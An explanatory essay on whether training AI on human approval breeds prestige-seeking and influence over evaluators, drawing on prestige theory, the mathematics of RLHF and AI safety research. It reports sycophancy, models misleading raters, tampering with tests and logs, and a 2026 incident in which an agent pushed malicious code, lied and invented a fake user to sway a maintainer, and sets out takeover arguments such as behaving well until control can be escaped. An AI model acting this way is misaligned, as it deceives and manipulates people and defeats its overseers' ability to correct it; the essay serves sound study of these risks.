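# Does training AI on human approval select for prestige-seeking and influence over evaluators?

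## Esteem among people and approval in AI training

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained partly on judgments of their answers. A person, or a program standing in for one, marks an answer as better or worse, and training makes answers like the favoured ones more common. Any training of this kind is training on approval, and the person or program that judges is the evaluator. The method did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants, but it has also produced models that flatter their evaluators, and some that mislead or manipulate them.

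People evolved under the judgment of others too, and many of them want esteem for its own sake. Some researchers therefore suspect that training AI on approval is the start of social ambition, meaning a desire for standing or influence that persists outside the setting in which it was rewarded. Others see approval-seeking as a narrow failure of grading that better grading would fix. A third view is that models learn approval-seeking by imitating the people whose writing they trained on, while external reward produces something unlike the human desire for esteem. Each view depends on how closely winning esteem among people resembles winning reward in training.

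### Prestige and dominance

People can reach high rank in a group in two ways, through dominance or prestige. Dominance is rank gained through force or the threat of it, like a bully's. Prestige is rank that others grant freely because they admire someone or want to learn from them, as they might with the best canoe-builder in a village. Both the bully and the canoe-builder get their way more often than other people do, but the bully's victims would stop deferring as soon as they safely could.

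Humans share dominance with many other animals, but prestige needs a separate explanation. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) proposed one based on learning in *The evolution of prestige*, and Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) lay out the argument in three steps in *The Big Man Mechanism*. First, people depend on skills they could not invent alone, so they benefit from copying others, especially the most skilled. Natural selection therefore favoured learners who could rank the people around them by skill. Second, those learners had to compete for access, since a great hunter can take only so many companions along, and the ones who offered something in return got closer to him. They helped with his projects, deferred to him in conversation, praised him in public and brought him gifts. Third, once this was common, a newcomer who could not yet tell good hunting from bad could start by copying the person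 everyone else deferred to.

So prestige is a kind of exchange. People get the chance to learn from someone skilled, and in return they give that person help, praise and gifts, and listen to what he says. They do this willingly because they benefit from it and can go to someone else if the lessons are poor. Henrich and colleagues quote the anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown on the Andaman Islands, where younger men gathered around a man known for hunting, generosity and good temper. They gave him presents and helped him cut his canoes, and his opinion on any subject outweighed that of older men.

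The theory also predicts this influence on any subject. A learner watching the best hunter sees him leave early, eat carrots, pray before he shoots, blacken his face with charcoal and put a third feather on his arrows. She cannot tell which of these habits help him catch game, so she copies most of them, and his influence spreads well beyond hunting.

Henrich and Gil-White describe learners as disposed to "sycophantically ingratiate themselves" with the people they copy. A chatbot that flatters its user is therefore more like the learner than the person being copied, and its flattery is weak evidence that it likes being admired. The theory also mainly explains why people defer to those they admire. Why the admired person would enjoy that deference is a separate question, and the usual answer starts with the rewards of high rank, including its link with having more children.

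Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, put 800 people into groups of ten and had them judge whether blue or yellow dots were in the majority on a screen. Participants then chose a group member to copy. They could see how often others had copied each member, and how accurate each had been over the last one, three, five or ten trials. With only one trial to go on, they weighted prestige 3.35 times as heavily as accuracy. With ten, they weighted it 0.40 times as heavily. Participants therefore relied on prestige most in the one-trial condition, where it hardly tracked skill. The estimated link there was 0.08, with a range that included zero, compared with 0.41 in the ten-trial condition. Morgan and colleagues still judge the habit adaptive, because with better information the group's choices combined many noisy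 observations into a useful signal.

Field evidence is less consistent. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, review work on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, where a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim, the strength of his bow draw and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Other field studies in their review measured perceived rather than actual skill, or did not separate prestige from holding office, and they conclude that a link between prestige and skill is hard to confirm or rule out. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports both kinds of hierarchy in real groups, but no relation between either and knowledge of the task. Chellappoo (2021) raises a more basic objection, arguing that two studies often cited for a built-in bias towards copying the prestigious fit just as well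 with people choosing whoever serves their goals. The distinction between coerced and voluntary deference still holds, but the claim that voluntary deference reliably goes to the most skilled person has less support. AI training has a similar gap between what evaluators favour and what is actually good.

### How training on approval works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that has learned only to continue text. If asked for the capital of France, the model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three steps that turn such a model into an assistant, as OpenAI carried them out for InstructGPT in 2022.

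First, developers train the model on worked examples of questions and answers, about ten thousand in InstructGPT's case. Next they have it write two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such picks (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) they fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The fitting uses a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

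P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large gap in favour of *a* gives a number close to 1. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

Suppose a user sends in a plan for a bakery and asks for an opinion. Answer A praises the plan warmly, while answer B points out that the rent would use up the profit. The rater picks A. The reward model currently scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.4, and this gap of 0.5 amounts to a 62% chance that a rater prefers A. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.47, and training reduces it by raising A's score and lowering B's. After many similar comparisons, the scores might be 1.6 and 0.2, which widens the gap to 1.4, raises the predicted chance to 80% and cuts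 the error to 0.22. These numbers don't show why the rater preferred A. The praise may have been deserved, or the rater may not have checked the rent.

In the third step the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise this quantity:

expected reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much it costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases its scores too far starts to exploit its mistakes. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) the penalty appears as a deduction from the reward of each answer:

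r(answer) − β × (log of its probability now − log of its probability at the start)

If β = 0.1 and training has already made the flattering answer eight times as likely as it was, the deduction is 0.1 × ln 8 ≈ 0.21, and the net score falls from 1.6 to 1.39. The critical answer has become half as likely, which raises its net score slightly, to 0.27. The flattering answer still scores much higher, so training keeps pushing the model towards it.

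Training stops shifting the odds only when the net scores are equal, which happens once the odds of a over b have been multiplied by e^(1.4/β). If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 1, the model ends up praising the plan 80% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer praise. With β at 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and with β at 0.1 they exceed a million to one, so a preference shared by four raters in five can become something the model does almost every time. Real training runs may stop well before this limit, but they move toward it.

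This set-up differs from the human trade in two ways. First, the reward is a number that determines how the model's parameters change, not something the model can keep or use as a hunter can a gift. Second, Lambert notes that in the standard form each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Prestige builds up because onlookers see others defer, but a score in this kind of training leaves no reputation for the next rater to see. In training on long conversations, however, an early reply can affect how the user responds later.

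### Who does the approving

Paid raters judged the answers in early RLHF and still judge some of them. Laboratories usually hire them through data companies, and Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks. The raters work from detailed written instructions and often mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers generally reduce to which answer was preferred. It is unclear whether raters follow the instructions or their own tastes. A rater has no personal stake in someone else's question, but one worry in the field is that people who write the prompt themselves will reward answers that agree with them.

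Users are in that position when they rate replies about their own plans, whether by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two replies. Companies sometimes train on these signals and sometimes only use them to compare models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how the company teaches its models to apply its principles. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, used such data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

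Most of the growth has been in automated evaluators, called graders. These include reward models and language models that read two answers and pick the better one. Lambert puts the cost of the latter at less than one cent per comparison, against a dollar or more for a human comparison. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, gives such a language model written principles to apply, and some developers now have a model write a checklist for each prompt and score answers against it. Other graders are programs that check facts, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes a set of tests. A model cannot raise its score on these checks by making a good impression, although it may find some other way to score well without doing the work.

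Laboratories now mix all of these. Lambert, in a text updated in September 2026, reports that NVIDIA combines human comparisons with AI feedback, that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI, and that DeepSeek used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences in the last stage of training its R1 model. Training on checkable problems takes a growing share of the computing. Leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset. They have not published their full training methods, and nobody outside them knows the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models.

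Much of the approval a current model receives is therefore second-hand, but it can still be harmful. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. An AI grader that rewards flattery every time pushes training toward it more strongly and steadily than a human rater who rewards it only occasionally.

### Agreeing, misleading, changing and wanting

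The bakery helps to separate four things that the word "approval-seeking" runs together.

A model agrees with its evaluator when it fits its answer to opinions the evaluator already has. The baker believes the plan is sound, so the model calls it sound. There is nothing wrong with this if the plan is sound. Agreement becomes sycophancy when the model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests.

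Misleading the evaluator means giving them a false belief about the work. For example, the model reports that it has checked the rent against local prices when it hasn't. The baker still wants a careful adviser, but she wrongly believes she has one. Better information would protect her, and she could get it by asking to see the prices.

A model can also change the standard by which an evaluator judges, which is different from misleading her. Over several weeks, it might persuade the baker that people who raise doubts are not on her side. Her ratings would rise without any improvement in the advice, and checking the facts would not lower them, because her idea of good advice would have changed. Misleading an evaluator and changing her standard are both forms of influence over evaluators, and either can happen by accident, because training can favour a phrase that has such an effect even if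 the model does not represent that effect.

Agreeing, misleading and changing are behaviors, while wanting standing for its own sake is a motive. A model could do all three to get a high score, or out of a habit that training reinforced, without caring about being admired. A model that did want standing might give the baker blunt and accurate advice, since skilled people earn prestige that way. Ratings alone cannot show which motive is at work. The informative cases are those where the motives would lead to different behavior, because no one is grading or because the model could gain standing only by accepting a lower score.

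## The case that training on approval breeds social ambition

At its strongest, the case that training on approval breeds social ambition runs as follows:

1. Among people, winning others' good opinion brought influence and children, so natural selection favoured people who wanted it.
2. Training on approval likewise rewards a model for winning favour.
3. Across many tasks, one general policy of tracking and shaping evaluators' opinions scores better than a large collection of separate rules.
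4. An aim learned in this way persists when the evaluator no longer has power over the model.

If all of this holds, a model could finish training with a desire for influence that nobody intended. The argument's precedent is human evolution, in which blind selection turned something useful into something people want for itself. Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who have done the most to develop the AI side of the argument, don't rely on that precedent. Their arguments could hold even if the human evidence were poor, and good human evidence would not by itself show that a trained model would develop the same desire.

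### What status brought people

The broadest test of whether higher-status men had greater reproductive success is a meta-analysis, *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016). It pooled 288 statistical associations from 46 studies, each linking a measure of a man's status (hunting ability, wealth, political influence or physical formidability) to a measure of his reproductive success, such as fertility or the number of his children who survived. The average correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so status statistically accounted for about 4% (0.19 squared) of the variation in reproductive success. The corresponding correlation among nonhuman primates was 0.80.

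Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no significant difference in the reproductive benefit of status between foragers and people who farmed or herded. Some anthropologists had suspected that status mattered little before farming, because hunter-gatherers tend to share food and resist anyone who tries to rule them. Selection for wanting status would then have been weak during most of the human past. The reproductive benefit came more from having more children than from keeping them alive. Higher status was correlated with lower child mortality only in societies where men could have several wives, and the correlation there was weak (−0.08).

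Even a correlation of 0.19 can produce a large change over many generations of selection. The standard formula for inherited traits multiplies the strength of selection by heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes. Suppose that wanting status correlates at 0.3 with having it, and that it affects reproduction only by that route. Its correlation with reproductive success is then 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057. If the spread in men's reproductive success is 0.7 times the average and the heritability of the desire is 0.3, the desire grows by 0.057 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.012 standard deviations per generation. If only men benefit, the rate halves to about 0.006, since each child also has a mother. The average desire for status would then rise by one standard deviation in roughly 170 generations, or a little under 5,000 years. Only the 0.19 comes from data, and the other inputs are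 illustrative.

Status itself may have had little effect on how many children these men fathered, since good health may help a man both hunt well and father many children. Wealth or physical strength can also raise a man's rank without anyone thinking well of him. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no significant difference between their measures of status, so their result is better evidence for a reproductive benefit from rank in general than from esteem in particular.

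Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) looked at esteem more directly in *Two ways to the top*. They put students who did not know each other into small groups and asked them to rank items by how useful they would be for surviving a crash landing on the moon. Each student made a private ranking before the group agreed on a joint one. Afterwards the students rated one another on influence, dominance (how intimidating they were) and prestige (how much others respected their knowledge). Cheng and colleagues also measured influence by how close the joint ranking came to each student's private one, rather than by ratings. Students high in either dominance or prestige had more influence on both measures, but only those high in prestige were also well liked. In a second experiment, new participants watched clips of these groups while a camera tracked their eyes, and they looked longer at people high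 in either dominance or prestige.

Being well regarded can therefore bring a person influence within a single meeting, though so can being feared. Neither study measured whether the influential people wanted to be admired. But since esteem brings influence, it is reasonable to infer that natural selection built a desire for it, because people who cared about esteem would have worked for it even when nobody had explained its benefits. Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige offers a reason why esteem would have kept bringing influence for many generations.

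All of this evidence concerns individuals with lasting reputations. Even the students in the moon puzzle, who met only once, had formed their habits among people who would remember their behavior. Training on single prompts gives a model no such reputation, so esteem could benefit the model in the same way only if its standing carried over from one evaluator to another.

### What training rewards

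The best supported of the four premises is that training rewards winning favour. It follows almost directly from the training method, as the praise for the bakery plan showed.

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023), who helped invent RLHF while leading alignment research at OpenAI, described a range of ways a model could earn reward without doing what people want. Flattery is at the mild end. In a more serious case, a model that knows how a human will test its code writes code that makes the tests malfunction. More serious still, it creates false logs to make its work look better in retrospect, or tampers with a server so that a human investigating remotely cannot tell what happened. At the far end, AI systems together take power from humans, after which nobody can go back and lower their scores.

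Developers move toward judging models by results partly because they are trying to be careful. If a model can pass a quick judgment through flattery, they run its code, and if bad code can pass the tests, they watch what happens after it goes into use. Christiano also expects them to rely more on results as AI systems work in fields that people understand less well. A person who can't follow a decision can still try it and see whether she likes the result. But judging by results gives a model more to gain from controlling what she sees.

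An audience member asked why a model would keep moving towards more dangerous behaviour if humans punished each step. Christiano agreed that it probably wouldn't move steadily. If people catch a model tampering with a server and give it a low score, tampering was a mistake even for a model that cares only about reward. He said training might then teach the model to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave only when nobody can mark it down. Either lesson would remove the bad behaviour that people can see, and he thought it "very unclear" which one training would produce.

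Another listener suggested avoiding this by having the system treat each rating as evidence about what the person really wants. The system would then have no reason to interfere with the rating, just as a doctor has no reason to tamper with a thermometer. Christiano replied that the proposal depends on what the system assumes about people's wishes before it sees any ratings, and about how the ratings come about. If the second assumption is wrong, the system could still end up pursuing high ratings instead of what people want. For example, it might take every thumbs up from a flattered user as proof of good advice.

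### One policy or many rules

Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the fullest case for a general policy in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do almost any job a person can do at a computer. Alex learns from human feedback on a very wide range of tasks. Cotra assumes that Magma is racing its competitors, that this training is enough to produce a highly capable system, and that the company's safety work consists mainly of rewarding behaviour that looks good and punishing behaviour that looks bad.

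Cotra argues that to do well on such varied work, Alex has to understand the world in detail, including human psychology and the fact that it is in training. The people who judge Alex have biases and make mistakes, so on some tasks an honest answer scores worse than one written to suit the judge. She concludes that a model that works out what will earn a high score and does that, honestly or not, outscores a model that is always honest. She calls this strategy "playing the training game".

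Suppose raters judge 1,000 tasks and, on 50 of them, prefer a worse answer that looks better. A capable model that always gives its best answer would win approval on 950 tasks, while a model that predicts what raters will prefer and writes that would win approval on all 1,000. The two models behave identically on the 950 tasks, so only the ratings on the other 50 distinguish them, and those all favour the second model. More careful raters who made only ten such mistakes would weaken this incentive but not reverse it.

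The same example shows why one policy might beat many rules. If the raters' 50 mistakes come in 25 kinds, such as trusting code with tidy comments or preferring cheerful forecasts, each kind appears only twice. A model that learns a separate rule for each kind has only two examples per rule, and none of the rules prepares it for a new kind of mistake. If it 
instead learns what raters are like, it can use that knowledge on new tasks.

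But a crude rule may get most of the benefit. If "sound confident" wins 30 of the 50 misjudged tasks, a general policy of understanding the raters wins only 20 more in 1,000, and training may settle on the crude rule because it finds that first. The general policy also loses its advantage wherever a program can check answers reliably, because the model then has to be right to score well. How much the policy gains therefore depends on how varied the evaluators' errors are and whether the model is capable enough to exploit them. Cotra's argument makes such a policy plausible for very capable models trained on very varied tasks, but whether real models have learned one has to be measured.

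The premise also combines tracking evaluators' opinions with shaping them. In the example, the predictor wins on all 1,000 tasks by tracking opinion, without changing anybody's mind. Shaping opinion would gain it nothing unless the evaluator will judge again later or would reject every answer the model can give. An argument that training rewards tracking is therefore only part of an argument that it rewards influence over evaluators. Whether training also rewards shaping depends on how developers set it up.

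### When the evaluator loses control

A learned aim will almost certainly persist when training ends, because the model's parameters then stop changing. A model that flatters raters at the end of training will still flatter users when it is first released. People likewise still crave sugar, even though most of them can now get it easily. It is harder to predict what the model will do in situations that training never included, especially when the people who used to score it can no longer correct it.

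Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training may select for what he called influence-seeking patterns. His examples included organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to spread in any large system unless something holds them back, because influence helps them gain more. Machine learning searches through a huge number of possible policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world well enough, any that seek influence will also score well, because scoring well leads people to deploy and rely on them. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a system that wants to help from one that helps in order to gain influence.

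Christiano did not know how often training would come across influence-seeking policies, and he gave reasons on both sides. Influence is useful for almost any goal, so a great many goals lead to seeking it, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. On the other hand, training makes small changes to a policy that is already doing fairly well, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to pursue influence effectively. But if the model's idea of the right thing is slightly off, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a small improvement in that idea would. He concluded that influence-seeking was very plausible by default.

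He also thought it would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. Similarly, a political candidate who wants office for its own sake has good reason to talk about public service.

Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by following Alex after its release. Many copies of Alex do research and run projects, and events soon move too quickly for people to follow. Until then, Alex got reward by doing what people approved of. But somebody enters that reward as a number on a computer, and a system that can take over the computer can secure the reward without pleasing anyone. If Alex cares about reward, it then has a motive to take control. If Alex cares about another goal it picked up in training, it had reason to behave well while people could still change it, and it can pursue that goal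 more freely once they can't. Punishing early signs of trouble may only select for patience, because a model that waits for a real opportunity never shows those signs.

Christiano's 2023 talk extends this to many systems. While takeover is impossible, they all behave well, since any that rebelled would lose. If they share a flaw, they may all change their behaviour together when rebellion starts to look likely to succeed. He compared this to a coup, where each officer's decision depends on what he expects the others to do, and a war or another shock can shift everyone's expectations. He put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent", well short of very likely, and expected that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear beforehand.

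These arguments support only part of the fourth premise. In each of them, the model seeks approval because people have power over it. Once they lose that power, it stops seeking approval but keeps pursuing influence, or whatever goal the influence served. Someone who wants esteem for its own sake still cares what others think after he has beaten them, whereas the systems Christiano and Cotra describe would have no further use for anyone's good opinion. That still counts as social ambition if it includes a lasting desire for influence over people, but it has little in common with a desire for prestige. This account also remains conjecture, because no experiment can fully reproduce the decisive case, a model that could actually escape correction.

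### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. He said this could in theory lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals correlated with reward, and that recent incidents suggested the danger was no longer only theoretical. He put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

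In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened them by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. In an interview published the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk for the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%.

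The coin-flip estimate assumes that development doesn't slow, so it can't be compared directly with September's 15%, which allowed for a possible slowdown. The one-year figure did go up, but much of Christiano's concern was about speed. He told Patel that if development did not slow, there was perhaps a one in three chance within a year of superintelligence, meaning systems much better than humans at almost everything. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarked that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. His higher numbers therefore mostly reflect how soon he thinks the danger could arrive, and we can learn much less from them about whether approval in particular produces ambition.

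The lectures did address that question in places. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the two men both complained that training gives AI a reason to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help. Hinton distinguished producing "answers that humans like" from pursuing the goals that people intended. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. He added that a system working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other.

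His main example came from a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. To complete its task, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, where programmers share code. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, was an obstacle. The agent lied about what it had done and, as Field describes, invented a user of the software to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. Christiano called such false identities sock puppets. They exploit people's habit of judging someone by how others treat them, which the theory of prestige also describes. The institute later replayed the scenario and reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

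The incident shows that a model can, without being asked, use social pressure on someone who had no part in scoring it. The model used that pressure to finish a task, and nothing in the episode suggests that it wanted influence over the maintainer for any other purpose. The incident also doesn't show where the model learned the tactic. It could have come from training on approval, from training that rewards finished tasks, or from the internet text that models first learn from, which contains many examples of people using fake accounts to win arguments.

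According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He doubts this will be enough for superintelligence, and he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping it under control.

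## The case that flattery is a narrow failure of grading

If a rater rewards a model for praising a bad bakery plan and flattery follows, the simplest explanation is that the model learned from the rater's mistake. On this view, a model learns whatever its evaluators wrongly reward, as a habit tied to the kind of situation where they rewarded it. For example, a model whose raters like cheerful forecasts learns to give them, but it may still report a failed calculation plainly because it was never rewarded for hiding one.

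People who hold this view can accept that training rewards winning favour, which is the best supported step of the four-premise argument for social ambition. They reject the next step, that many small rewards add up to one general policy for handling evaluators. If no such policy forms, only a collection of bad habits persists after evaluators lose control. The view also implies that an evaluator who sees more of the work will get better conduct rather than the same misconduct better hidden, a prediction Christiano and Cotra would not make with confidence.

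### What reward does to a model

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a mechanism for this view in 2022. Many of his colleagues assumed that a system trained with reward would come to want reward. Turner replied that reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it drops rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the activity in the robot's network concerns the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the press strengthens that activity. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no motive to seize the button, because no press has ever strengthened a plan to do so.

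The arithmetic of training supports him on this narrow point. In the simplest version of the method, each answer changes the model by this amount:

learning rate × (score of the answer − average score) × (direction that makes the answer more likely)

In the bakery example, praise scored 1.6 and criticism 0.2. If the model is equally likely to give either, the average score is 0.9. When it praises the plan, the answer scores 0.7 above average, and the update raises the log-odds of praise by 0.35 times the learning rate (0.35 is 0.7 times the 0.5 chance of the other answer). When it criticises the plan, the answer scores 0.7 below average, and the update makes criticism less likely, which raises the log-odds of praise by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such update moves the chance of praise from 50% to 50.9%. The score sets the size and direction of the update but is never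 part of the model's input.

Turner argued that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that reliably goes with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object there, training an agent to reach the goal also trains it to reach red things. Turner was answering the objection that training should favour models that care about their scores, because it keeps models that score well. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people care how many copies of their genes exist.

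In that last example, esteem was one of the things that went with reproductive success, and people came to want it for itself. In training on approval, a pleased evaluator is what most regularly goes with a high score. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model will want its score, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will want approval.

The argument also doesn't settle how broadly a learned habit will apply. An update prompted by the bakery plan changes parameters that the model also uses for questions about health, poetry and politics. If the praise was a reflex set off by the words "my business plan", the update strengthens that reflex. But if the model was estimating what this person hoped to hear, the update makes it rely more on such estimates, which could affect its answers to almost anyone. The narrow view is right only if the first case is typical.

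The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the essayist Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that predict how much reward each option would bring and choose the highest. Turner had limited his claim to algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, without such planning, as the usual methods for language models do. But he has since given up one supporting argument, which assumed that a learner receives reward before it has any idea what reward is. A language model has read about reward, graders and AI training before anyone scores its answers, so a thought like "what would score well here?" can occur early, and an update can strengthen it like any other. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task.

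### What the audience can see

The evolutionary case for ambition has a counterpart on this side. Many people behave decently when nobody is looking, which is odd if they evolved under the judgment of others and that judgment rewards a good impression. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, explain this by partner choice. People who can choose whom to hunt or trade with will leave a partner who takes too much, so those who share fairly get more chances to cooperate. Similarly, on reefs, cleaner fish eat parasites off larger clients but sometimes cheat by eating the clients' mucus instead. A cheated client swims off to another cleaner, and cleaners cheat less when a potential client is nearby.

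Cleaner fish that behave well only in front of clients aren't virtuous, and people could in principle do the same. Baumard and colleagues imagine two possible partners with equally good records. Bob respects other people's interests when it benefits him, and Ann respects them because she thinks she should. Bob will cheat once the circumstances favour it, so anyone would choose Ann if they could tell the two apart, and the question is whether people can detect the difference.

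Baumard and colleagues argue that people can often tell whether someone is really moral or only pretending. In one experiment they cite, 122 secondary school students played an anonymous game that measured their generosity, then guessed what their classmates had done. Their guesses were better than chance, and most accurate for friends and for classmates they disliked. In another, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought less of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who saved the boy. People also gossip, so someone who slips once can lose the trust of a whole community. Baumard and colleagues conclude that the most efficient way to keep a good reputation may be to deserve it.

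The advantage of genuine fairness depends on the odds of exposure. Suppose that cheating a partner gains Bob 1 unit and that exposure loses him 50 in partnerships. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below about 2%. If Bob could recognise those occasions without error, he would do better than Ann. But he has to guess, and one wrong guess cancels the gains from fifty right ones. Genuine fairness does better when the audience is well informed and its attention is hard to predict.

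Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition between AI developers is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) argues that domestication is a closer comparison, a reply he developed with his colleague Simon Friederich. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and select hard against aggression, so most dogs are friendly. AI companies likewise decide which models to develop and release, and they hurry to correct a chatbot that behaves dangerously.

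But Boudry also quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on the whole machinery of life. An owner can't tell a dog that is gentle by temperament from one that is gentle only in front of its owner. Boudry concedes that dogs still bite and that thousands of years of breeding have not removed farm animals' instinct for self-preservation.

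In both comparisons, what gets selected depends on what the audience can observe. Partners who have heard years of gossip about someone can select for fairness, but a breeder who sees animals only in the yard selects for how they behave there. A rater who reads one answer for a few minutes is closer to the breeder.

The bakery example can show how often a rater must catch false claims for training to favor honesty. Suppose an answer falsely claims that the model has checked local rents. It scores 1.6 if the rater believes it and −1 if she catches the lie, while an answer admitting that the rents are unchecked scores 0.8. If she catches a proportion d of such lies, the false answer scores 1.6 − 2.6d on average, which is below 0.8 when d is above about 31%. Training therefore still favors the honest answer if she misses two in three of these lies.

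However, this threshold applies separately to each kind of claim the model can distinguish. If raters catch 90% of false sums but only 5% of false claims about rents, they catch almost half of all lies on average, but training will still teach the model to lie about rents. The model would be honest about arithmetic and dishonest about rents, and neither habit would come from a general attitude to raters. This is what people mean when they call flattery a local failure of grading.

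### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether training on approval makes models misleading. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by telling them to deceive or by giving them rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would make models misleading without anyone intending it.

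They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what was right with what people believed was right. In the reading task, the model received a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a stated problem. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

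For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they built a grader to stand in for human judges. Judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the grader rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Its grades correlated with human judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments. True correctness correlated with human judgments at only 0.49.

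Then people judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and grader used in training | Rise in human approval | Human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
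|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grader trained on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, grader trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the first, readers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people don't explain it either.

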